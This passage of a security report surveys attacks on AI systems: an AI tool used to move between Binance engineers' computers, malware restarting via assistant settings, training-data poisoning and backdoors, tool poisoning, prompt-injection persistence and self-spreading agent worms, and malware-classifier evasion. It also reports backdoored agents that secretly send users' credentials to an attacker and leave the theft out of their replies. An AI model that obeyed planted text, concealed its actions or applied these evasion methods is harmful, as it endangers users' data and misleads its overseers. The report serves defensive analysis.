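The tool may have had administrative access to staff computers and carried out orders that appeared to come from engineer B. That would be another confused deputy, in which an AI tool gives an intruder new permissions. The attackers may instead have planted something in the tool that A's and C's own assistants later read or ran. Or they may have exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool or copied credentials stored in it. In either of those last two cases, the language model may have had no part in the attack.

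Press accounts fill this gap differently. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a "flaw" in the tool, a word that does not appear in the passages of the report that other outlets quote. That article and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) also say the attackers took over the engineers' "wallets" on 20 October, while The Block and Infosecurity Magazine say devices or machines. Computers fit the timeline better, because attackers who already controlled the wallets would hardly have needed to log in to C's computer with A's credentials nine days later. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) similarly confuses the events of June by describing the tampered download as an AI tool, when the engineer had only been trying to install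 one.

Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The permissions may have been a problem, although a company would probably rebuild any system that intruders had used. More details may follow, since the investigation continues and Binance has promised an independent review, but the company says it will keep some of its security measures private.

### Was the AI tool the only novelty?

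According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in the Jerusalem Post that this attack depended on the victim's own AI, whereas experts usually worry about the AI that hackers have. Segal says the rest of the attack did not require a language model. Segal's list covers the tampered installation software, the bogus recruiter, the file that carried the malware, the reuse of credentials, and permissions for deploying software that were too broad.

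The timeline largely supports this. North Korean groups have used fake job offers for years, and Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 alone, many of them using similar methods. But the list leaves out the Ethereum authorisation, which Binance itself calls advanced. Using a victim's AI was not new either, because the Nx malware had done that 14 months earlier. The intruders do seem to have done something new by using a company's internal AI tool to get from one employee's computer to others during a very large theft.

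It is harder to say whether the theft depended on the tool. The attackers had already reached engineer A in June without any AI, but lost that access when Binance's staff noticed. In October they returned to A through the AI tool, found the deployment token, and went undetected for nine days. They used the tool at an important point, to move from an engineer with no stated role in wallets to two who worked on them. But attackers have many other ways to move between computers inside a company, and outsiders can't tell which would have worked from B's machine.

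The malware on B's computer involved no AI and went unnoticed for longer than nine days, so the nine days aren't evidence that intrusions through AI tools are harder to spot. The deployment token looks at least as important as the AI tool. If using the token had required a second person's approval, control of A's computer would have been much less useful to the intruder.

### Settings that start malware again

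The Nx malware also sabotaged its victims' computers by adding a line to the files a terminal reads when it opens, so each new terminal window tried to shut the machine down. Malware authors have long used such start-up files to make their programs run repeatedly.

In 2026 attackers applied the same idea to coding assistants with a worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself. The worm, called Mini Shai-Hulud, spread through software packages. Some assistants have a settings file where developers can list commands to run automatically at certain moments, for example to load the latest version of a project when a session starts. Mini Shai-Hulud changed these settings so that opening the assistant ran the malware again.

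The scaffolding reads the settings and runs the command before the language model chooses any action, so even a model that refused every harmful request would not stop the command. In the Nx attack, by contrast, the malware had to prompt the model for help, and the model sometimes refused.

Altered settings also make cleanup harder. Removing the tampered package doesn't undo changes the malware has made elsewhere, and the developer may restart the malware just by going back to work. Some assistants can keep their settings inside a project's folder, so colleagues who copy the project may receive the altered file too. Kurmi advised Nx victims to check their terminal start-up files and the command history of their AI tools. After an infection like Mini Shai-Hulud, victims would also have to check the assistants' settings.

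### Stolen AI accounts and keys

Intruders can also steal the keys a victim uses to access AI services. In the Nx attack, most of the working secrets that the AI searches found were keys for cloud platforms and AI services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and LangSmith. OpenAI keys were also among the most common types in GitGuardian's count of everything stolen.

A stolen key to a model lets the thief run it at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. If the thief uses it to write malware or plan a break-in, the provider's records point to the victim, who may lose the account. This falls between misuse and compromise as defined earlier, because the thief gets roughly what a paying customer could buy, but through someone else's account.

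A key of this kind is usually worth less to an intruder than control of an assistant on a developer's computer, because it doesn't give access to the developer's files and tools. But some AI services store a lot of private material. LangSmith, for instance, keeps records of what AI applications receive and produce, which can include customers' messages. Someone who steals the login to a chatbot account may be able to read past conversations and uploaded documents, and use any email or file storage the owner has connected. Programs that hold keys for many AI services are especially attractive to intruders, and one of them, LiteLLM, became a target in 2026.

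Stolen keys keep working until somebody cancels them. GitHub removed the public repositories containing the Nx victims' secrets within hours, but more than a day later Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub keys were still valid. The figure fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled them in bulk. Many victims could not have acted sooner because they didn't know about the leak. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations that were affected, and the vast majority replied that this was the first they had heard of it.

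## Tampered models, extensions and add-ons

In the Nx and Binance cases, intruders gave orders to AI tools that their victims were already using. An attacker can also tamper with an AI system before anyone starts using it, by altering the model, the software that delivers it or the add-ons that give it new abilities.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

A model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with the code as ordinary malware. A malicious model file can run a program as soon as someone loads it. Malware scanners can look for that program, but a backdoor in the weights contains no program for them to find.

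Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. If that text repeatedly pairs a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, with a certain behaviour, the model learns the pairing just as it learns that "sincerely" often follows "Yours" at the end of a letter. Adding such examples is called poisoning the training data. Ordinary tests miss the resulting backdoor because they almost never contain the trigger, and without it the model behaves normally. Safety training may not remove it either. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

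### The 250-document result

Language models first learn from a vast amount of web text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. Outsiders can influence pretraining because anyone can publish a web page. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

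Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

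The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic fine-tuning. In separate experiments, they poisoned the fine-tuning data so that models would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that none of this proves 250 documents could teach a frontier model (one of the most capable available) a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

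### Backdoors that run commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that more harmful backdoors are possible. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the resulting models on clean data to act as agents that run commands. When the trigger was present, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, tried to download and run an attacker's program on 92.7% of test requests. It almost never did so without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests matched those of a clean model.

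The 92.7% is the share of requests on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an 8% chance of success on each would be enough to produce that figure. The measure makes sense for an attacker who can wait, because an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times, but it doesn't give the chance that the attack succeeds on a single encounter.

The result also depends heavily on the trigger. The 92.7% rate was for a trigger consisting of file paths that contain a particular company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it.

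Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent tried to run the program on 1.4% of requests. The full amount was 200 times larger, or about 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not test small amounts with the file-path trigger, so nobody knows how few documents a dangerous backdoor would take.

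### Getting poisoned text into the training data

An attacker who posts text on the web can't be sure that developers will train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. About 71.9% of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the kind of filters that developers use. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

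0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting. Getting 500,000 in would take roughly 380 million attempts. Even 250 poisoned pages may not be enough, however. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and a short comment may well have less effect on a model.

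Other kinds of training data can be cheap to poison. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of images, would cost about $60.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments favouring one company over a rival. Fine-tuning removed more of this bias from the larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with success under the file-path trigger rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Both findings could be right, because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may weaken a general preference without affecting a response to a trigger that those conversations never contain. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so extending either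 trend to them would be risky.

### Publishing a model with a backdoor

An attacker can avoid the uncertainty of web poisoning by training a model and giving it away. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many developers fine-tune one and upload the result. People choose among these models largely by test scores.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built coding agents of this kind that worked normally until the date in their standing instructions reached a chosen year. After that, the agents still did what the user asked, but on at least 99.6% of requests they also sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Under standard settings, their replies never mentioned the theft. The original model, shown the same extra action, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the agents had learned to leave it out. The researchers had trained them on ordinary conversations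 with the theft added and the replies unchanged, without rewarding silence.

In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it regularly did with about 1,000 or more. Someone who controls all the training data can easily add that many, and would probably find it harder to persuade people to use the model.

### Finding a backdoor

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, searches for the trigger. Poisoned models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them, so the scanner collects these fragments and ranks possible triggers by how strongly they capture the model's attention and narrow its range of answers. Microsoft also found that an incomplete or slightly wrong trigger often works, which makes the search easier. However, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found strings close to the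 trigger of one well-known test model, and none of them activated the backdoor.

The scanner needs the weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's online service. It also works best on backdoors with one fixed response. A backdoor that made a coding agent write subtly insecure programs would be harder to find.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, creating about 800 backdoored models. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger. The most successful method was also the simplest. It tried about 24,000 words and word fragments in turn and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, while three more elaborate search methods never found it. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the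 list of candidates, and a real defender couldn't count on it being there, especially if it was a phrase or a topic.

Defenders can also monitor what the agent does instead of looking for the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues put a small classifier in front of their agents' tools and had a second language model review the actions the classifier rated most dangerous. Together they caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. But all the thefts used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise thefts that use other commands.

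### Poisoning a security classifier

Developers of malware classifiers have to train them on files written by attackers. Because malware keeps changing, they retrain the classifiers on new samples, many of which come from outside sources. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, identified crowdsourced collections of suspicious files as a natural place for attackers to insert poisoned samples. An attacker who planted a backdoor could then add its trigger to new malware to make the classifier label it harmless. Poisoning can also make a classifier flag a legitimate program as malicious, and security software might then block it.

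In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated both outcomes by attacking the labels that mark a classifier's training files as malicious or benign. Developers often take these labels from antivirus products or from VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with dozens of such products. Antivirus products rely heavily on exact patterns, so a tiny change to a file can flip the label they give it. The same change barely alters the input to a classifier that uses broader features, so the classifier learns the wrong label for something that closely resembles the original file.

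The researchers' targets included WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. About 100 altered copies of a target, or 0.06% of the training files, were enough to make all eight classifiers in the study misclassify it. They labelled WannaCry harmless and the antivirus program malicious. When the researchers attacked 60 targets together, they succeeded 92% of the time, although the altered copies then made up 3.7% of the training files. The classifiers' overall accuracy barely changed, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the strongest of six defences.

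Yang and colleagues got those labels from 13 antivirus products that they ran themselves. They also ran a smaller check on the real VirusTotal. Thirty altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26. Developers commonly label a file malicious at about ten detections, so an outsider could apparently get harmless software mislabelled. Thirty altered malware files fell from about 52 detections to 29, so they would have kept the correct label. The attack works only if developers collect the altered files for training.

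Attackers may be able to plant a backdoor in a malware classifier without changing any labels in its training data. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) added triggers to correctly labelled harmless files, so that the classifier learned to associate the triggers with harmless files. With 1% of the training data poisoned, up to 99% of the malware that the clean classifier had caught evaded detection when the trigger was added. A common filter removed virtually all the poisoned files containing the most effective triggers, but only about 6% of those containing another trigger, which still succeeded 94% of the time. The researchers changed numerical descriptions of files and did not build working malware, which would be harder.

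An attack's success also varies with the classifier. In *RAMP* (2026), an attack with 1% poison succeeded about 73% of the time against one malware detector and 14% against a related one. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found that adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful when a second system monitored changes in incoming files.

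### The Amazon Q release

Attackers can tamper with the software around a model without changing the model itself. In July 2025 someone slipped an instruction to delete data into version 1.84 of the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to the VS Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub access token with too many permissions in the project's build pipeline. The breach put the attacker's instruction in an official release from a publisher that users trusted.

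The added code ran when the extension started and tried to call Q's command-line agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that an error in the code made the call fail. Amazon concluded that the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems, according to the bulletin text in OffSeq's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*. Amazon told users to update to version 1.85.

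Amazon's customers escaped harm because the attacker made a programming mistake. Without it, the model might still have refused the instruction, as the assistants sometimes did when the Nx malware called them a month later, but nobody knows how often it would have refused.

### Malicious skills and tampered tool descriptions

OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on other people's computers, gains new abilities through add-ons called skills. Users can download these from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal reported malicious packages posing as OpenClaw skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hidden routines in them that could run commands on the user's computer. Because OpenClaw has extensive access to the computers it runs on, a malicious skill could also download more malware or find and steal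 files.

The attackers therefore exposed people looking for add-ons to working malware. Google gives no number of victims or confirmed losses, so the harm is unknown. ClawHub now sends every new skill to VirusTotal's Code Insight, an AI tool that reads the files, including any written by attackers, to examine what the code does. ClawHub then blocks or labels suspicious skills.

Agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions, so a description alone can also mislead an agent. In tool poisoning, an attacker supplies a tool with instructions planted in its description. The agent may then call the tool when it shouldn't, giving the attacker control over that step and any data the agent passes along.

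Many experiments have tested this attack on a single decision. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it over a 20-step task. A small model ignored a simple version from the start, and success against larger models quickly fell to almost zero. As the record of earlier steps grew, the models apparently stopped connecting the planted instruction with the situation it was meant for. Computer-optimised wording lasted much longer and also worked on models it had not been optimised for. These laboratory tests suggest that simple tampering is less dangerous in long tasks than single-step results imply.

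### Which routes attackers use

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Who is exposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Perhaps 190,000 pages for 250 documents; unknown for dangerous behaviour | Everyone who uses the finished model | Experiments |
| Free model with a backdoor | About 1,000 poisoned examples and a convincing model | Anyone who adopts the model | Experiments |
| Poisoned malware samples | About 100 altered files per target | Users of classifiers trained on them | Experiments, with a partial check on VirusTotal |
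| Tampered official extension | Access to one overly powerful token | Everyone who installs the release | A real attack that failed |
| Malicious skill | Writing and uploading a package | Anyone who installs it | Real packages, harm unknown |
| Tampered tool description | Writing a description and getting the tool connected | Agents connected to the tool | Experiments |

Poisoned web text has the greatest potential reach, but the real attacks here used extensions and skills, which required no knowledge of how to train a model. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group judged frontier models highly resistant to direct compromise and found that attackers in general were targeting the libraries, connectors and skills around them, as in the thefts involving LiteLLM. The altered assistant settings that restarted the Mini Shai-Hulud worm were also outside the model itself.

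Google sells frontier models and has an interest in calling them resistant, but the incidents it lists do support the claim about surrounding components. Those incidents are weaker evidence that nobody has poisoned a model, because a backdoor may leave no visible sign until someone uses the trigger, while a malicious package leaves a file that investigators can examine. Still, attackers have good reason to prefer the surrounding software. With a stolen publishing key, they can put hostile code on users' computers the same day. If they poison web text instead, they must wait for a developer to collect it, train on it and release the model, and the backdoor may not survive.

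## How a hijack persists and spreads from one agent to another

An attacker who hijacks an agent through planted text normally controls it only while the model is reading that text, so the next session starts clean. Tenet's false error report got around this limit by getting the agent to start an ordinary program, which kept running without the model. An attacker can also use text alone to make a hijack last and spread to other agents.

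### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of steps that leads to the attacker's goal. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to prompt injection. It uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that work like malware by manipulating an application's language model. The paper divides an attack into seven stages and records which of them appear in 36 published attacks from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below counts the 21 attacks from 2025 and 2026.

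| Stage | What happens | Attacks, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text gets into the material the model is reading | 21 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid (jailbreaking) | 20 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model checks which files, tools and accounts it can reach | 0 |
| Persistence | The planted text keeps its effect after the first response | 12 |
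| Command and control | The attacker sends the hijacked agent new orders | 1 |
| Lateral movement | The hijack reaches other agents, users, programs or devices | 8 |
| Actions on objective | The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data | 21 |

Attacks can skip or combine stages. Fifteen of the 21 went through at least four stages, and none of the 36 went through more than five.

Among the prominent attacks that Brodt and colleagues chose, persistence appeared in none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024 and 12 of the 21 since then. They conclude that prompt injection has evolved into a way of delivering malware. Part of the rise presumably reflects changes in the products, since planted text can't persist in an assistant that stores nothing. The recent rate of 57% may not hold for prompt injections in general, because the sample includes only prominent attacks.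 Security researchers and companies demonstrated all 12 of the recent persistent attacks, so the count is good evidence that commercial products allow persistence but weak evidence of how often criminals use it.

Lateral movement can be as limited as a hijacked assistant opening another program on the same device. Only two of the eight recent cases, AgentHopper and ZombieAgent, involved an attack that copies itself to new victims.

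### How planted text outlasts a session

Many assistants have a memory feature that saves notes, such as the user's preferences. The scaffolding adds these notes to the text the model reads in later sessions. If text planted in a web page gets the assistant to save a note the attacker chose, the model will read that note in every later session, even if the user never opens the page again. Brodt and colleagues cite a September 2024 demonstration in which a web page planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it keep leaking data.

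In a weaker form of persistence, the planted text stays in an email, document or calendar invitation. It affects the model only when the assistant retrieves that item, usually because it seems relevant to a request. Six of the 12 recent cases were of this kind. Another case lasted only until the session ended, which hardly fits the paper's definition of persistence.

Some agents also keep their standing instructions in files that they can edit. OpenClaw loads several such files whenever a session starts. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on an isolated test system in which OpenClaw agents were made to write planted text into one of these files and were then restarted five times. The text was still there in all 90 trials, and the agents carried out the action it called for on 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the text had arrived. A model treats whatever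 is in that file as coming from its owner, so the agents had no reason to remove the text.

A saved note gives the attacker remote control if it sends the agent back to a page that the attacker can edit. Each time the agent rereads the page, it may find new instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to plant another note. A researcher demonstrated this with ChatGPT's memory in October 2024. In January 2026, a security company did something similar to Microsoft Copilot within a single session. These are the only two such cases among the 36. Attackers who can get an agent to run a program can more simply install ordinary remote-control malware.

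### Morris II

An agent that writes to other agents can pass planted text on to them. The best-known early experiment on this is Morris II, described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024). It is named after the first internet worm, from 1988.

The researchers built an email assistant that stored every message in a database. When a user asked for a draft, the assistant retrieved the stored emails most similar to the task and gave them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker's email contained text meant to override the model's rules, make it copy all of that text into the draft, and add private information from the user's other emails. If the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it and might later retrieve it and repeat the process, without anyone clicking a link or opening an attachment.

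The planted text affected the drafts' contents but not their recipients, so the attacker didn't receive the stolen information. The drafts did harm by exposing people's private details to their own correspondents.

Cohen and colleagues first tested the worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. For a later version of the paper, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails for each draft, about 20% of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the copied text and some private information, so the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. The worm succeeded less often when the assistant wrote a new email from only a subject line, because the planted email seemed less relevant and the assistant retrieved it less often.

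The researchers also passed the text through a chain of 20 employees. The model copied it exactly and leaked information more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh employee. By the twentieth, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model was reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64%.

In the chain test, however, the researchers gave the planted email to the model every time, which removed the retrieval step that had limited the worm's spread. Nobody read the drafts in either test. A user who looked at a draft before sending it might well have noticed a list of private details at the end.

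### When an outbreak grows

One new assistant for every five emails doesn't guarantee an epidemic. The result depends on how many messages a hijacked agent sends and how many of them reach other agents. Epidemiologists measure this with the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. A simple version for agents is

R = messages sent per hijacked agent × share read by another agent × chance of success

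where the chance of success is the chance that a message hijacks an agent that reads it. Suppose a hijacked agent sends 20 messages before someone cleans it up, and other agents read 30% of them. If 10% of those succeed, R is 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6. Each generation of hijacked agents is then smaller than the one before. One hijacked agent leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, including itself, and the outbreak dies.

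If 20% succeed, about the rate in Morris II, R is 1.2 and each generation is on average 20% larger than the last. R is the product of the three factors, so defenders could bring it back to 0.6 by halving any one of them.

An agent that stays hijacked for longer sends more messages. With a 10% success rate, an agent that sends 40 messages before its owner cleans it up hijacks more than one other agent on average, so the outbreak grows. An attacker can therefore turn a dying outbreak into a growing one by making each hijack last longer, without making the text any more persuasive.

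An outbreak can also die out by chance even when R is above 1. If each of the 20 messages independently has a 6% chance of being read and succeeding, an outbreak that starts from one agent has about a 67% chance of dying out. An attacker can reduce that risk by starting with many agents.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that all agents are equally well connected and equally easy to hijack, that there are always more clean agents to reach, and that the text doesn't change as agents copy it. It also doesn't show how fast an outbreak grows. With an R of 1.2, an outbreak might grow within minutes among agents that answer each other automatically, or over weeks if a person has to open a file at each step.

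### Spread through shared files

Several experiments in 2026 measured some of what the formula leaves out. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each simulated user has a personal assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants can't contact one another. They read and write files for their users, who share them as colleagues or friends would. The attacker plants text in one file. An assistant that reads it may save the attacker's goal in memory and later write it into an unrelated file, which another assistant reads.

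Assistants tend to garble the text when they copy it from memory, so in the main experiment the hijacked assistants also sent each new file to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a clean copy of the text into the file. This also gave the attacker the files' contents.

In 36 simulated groups of three to 12 people, one planted file led an average of 38% of assistants to save the goal when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The average was 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30 with three planted files, the share rose to between 60% and 80% even with Luna.

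Assistants hijacked early in the larger groups passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, called R, later fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. Most of the hijacked assistants (53%) infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the spread. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files its group read most. Defenders could therefore get a lot of protection from checking a few widely shared files.

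The files also outlasted the hijacks. In one simulation of at most 60 time steps, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next tampered file the assistant reads can infect it again.

These results should be discounted somewhat. The researchers counted an assistant as infected if the goal was in its memory, and the goals ranged from preferring a soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. They also tuned the planted text separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the text was getting past the first assistant in about 20% of runs. Luna had been about as resistant at a similar stage, so Grok may only have been more expensive to attack rather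 than more resistant. Blocking connections to unknown services would also disable the version of the attack that produced these figures.

### Spread through messages

Agents that talk to each other directly give an attacker a shorter route. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, hijacked OpenClaw agents passed planted text to others in a shared channel by sending the text itself, linking to a web page or recommending a malicious skill. In 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, the receiving agent saved the text, carried out the planted action after a restart and tried to pass the text on. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

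To project how fast the worm would spread, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent contacts five others per round. That gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new hijacks per round for the most easily hijacked model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for the most resistant. The figure of five is a guess, and the success rates allow up to three attempts on each target. Only 22% of first attempts on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded, which would give 1.1 new hijacks per round. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because real channels are full of other messages and people may notice an agent asking another to change its settings.

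*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from tests of whether agents could persuade one another to adopt an idea and pass it on. In a team of six coding agents, enthusiasm for whales spread fairly easily. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. The paper describes the risk as real but currently limited.

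Zhang and colleagues had much less success with warnings. Their strongest warning told agents never to change their own files at a stranger's request, but it only cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. The choice of models may explain some of this gap, and the kind of text probably matters too. An agent that has been warned can easily recognise a message urging it to join a movement, but the OpenClaw worm resembled routine set-up instructions. An attacker who wants to steal data doesn't need to recruit agents to a cause, so the OpenClaw result is the safer one to plan around.

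Copying errors slow both kinds of spread. In one of Papadopoulos's chains, a message promoting American dominance still spread, but after several agents it had become a message about the type of computer they ran on. In the OpenClaw tests, the worm travelled an average of 3.0 steps out of a possible five when agents had to write out the text, and 4.8 when they only had to recommend a skill. An attacker can avoid most of the errors by having agents pass on a link or a file.

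Blocking dangerous commands did not stop the OpenClaw worm from spreading. The agents could no longer carry out the planted action, but they still saved the worm's text and sent it to other agents. Running the agents' tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely, because changes made there never reached the real instruction file. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

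Attackers may not need their targets to run the same software. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spread without human action between different agent products, through files that the agents reload.

Another kind of AI worm spreads through ordinary software flaws rather than persuasion, so training agents to ignore planted text would do nothing against it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a language model looks for weaknesses in each computer and breaks in. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installs a copy of the model there to direct further attacks. Over seven days on a test network, the worm spread to about 20 computers per run.

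### Outside the laboratory

All of these worms ran on test systems. Cohen and colleagues kept Morris II away from real email services, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats it as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as an observed outbreak.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged during adversarial training of its own models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites this report to argue that self-copying injections are no longer only a research construct, but OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tools, so this too happened in a laboratory. The finding is still worrying because an automated search for successful attacks can apparently discover self-copying text without a person designing it.

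Better evidence of real activity comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers found 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours in early 2026. The posts show that people are planting text for other people's agents to read, but not how many agents obeyed it or whether any copied it into a new post.

The worms that have caused real damage in software packages, including Mini Shai-Hulud, spread in a more traditional way, by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish tampered versions of those developers' packages. The tampered packages then run on the computers of people who install them. Mini Shai-Hulud used coding assistants' settings to restart itself, but it did not have to persuade any agent to pass it on, so a model that better resisted planted text would not have slowed its spread.

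## How malware misleads the AI that analyses it

Mini Shai-Hulud could spread without persuading any AI system, but it still had to get past the tools that check software packages for malware, and some of these tools now use language models. In June 2026 a version called Hades carried text meant to make such a model stop before it reached the harmful code. Malware authors had already been deceiving AI detectors for years. Older detectors are trained classifiers, which also base their verdicts on material the attacker supplies.

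### How an attacker lowers a classifier's score

A classifier reduces a file to features, which are measurable properties such as its size, the system functions it uses or the text it contains. Training gives each feature a weight that reflects how well it separates malicious files from harmless ones. In the simplest design, the classifier calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a feature and each w is its weight. It blocks the file if the score reaches a threshold.

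Take an invented classifier with three features and a threshold of 4.

| Feature | Weight | Original malware | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads saved passwords | +3 | yes | yes |
| Contains scrambled code | +2 | yes | yes |
| Blocks of text typical of ordinary software | −0.5 each | none | three |
| Score | | 5 | 3.5 |

The attacker has added three blocks of text that the program never uses. The altered file still steals passwords, but its score is now below the threshold. The attacker only had to lower the score by a little over one point, using whatever could be changed without breaking the program. Real classifiers combine features in more complicated ways, but they have the same weakness, because a feature can be common in harmless files without making a file harmless.

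Researchers call this evasion. Unlike poisoning, it leaves the classifier's training alone and changes only the file.

One remedy is to forbid negative weights, so that adding material can never lower a score. The altered malware would then still score 5. But a legitimate password manager whose developers had scrambled its code to deter copying would also score 5, and nothing else about the program could lower its score. Negative weights prevent false alarms of this kind.

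In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that malware could evade an antivirus product from Cylance, a security company owned by BlackBerry. The product relied on a trained classifier and strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game, a bias Cylance had apparently introduced to stop false alarms. The researchers added text from the game to malicious files without changing what the files did. The product then accepted all ten of the most common malware samples from May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance changed the product but disputed that the flaw was a universal bypass.

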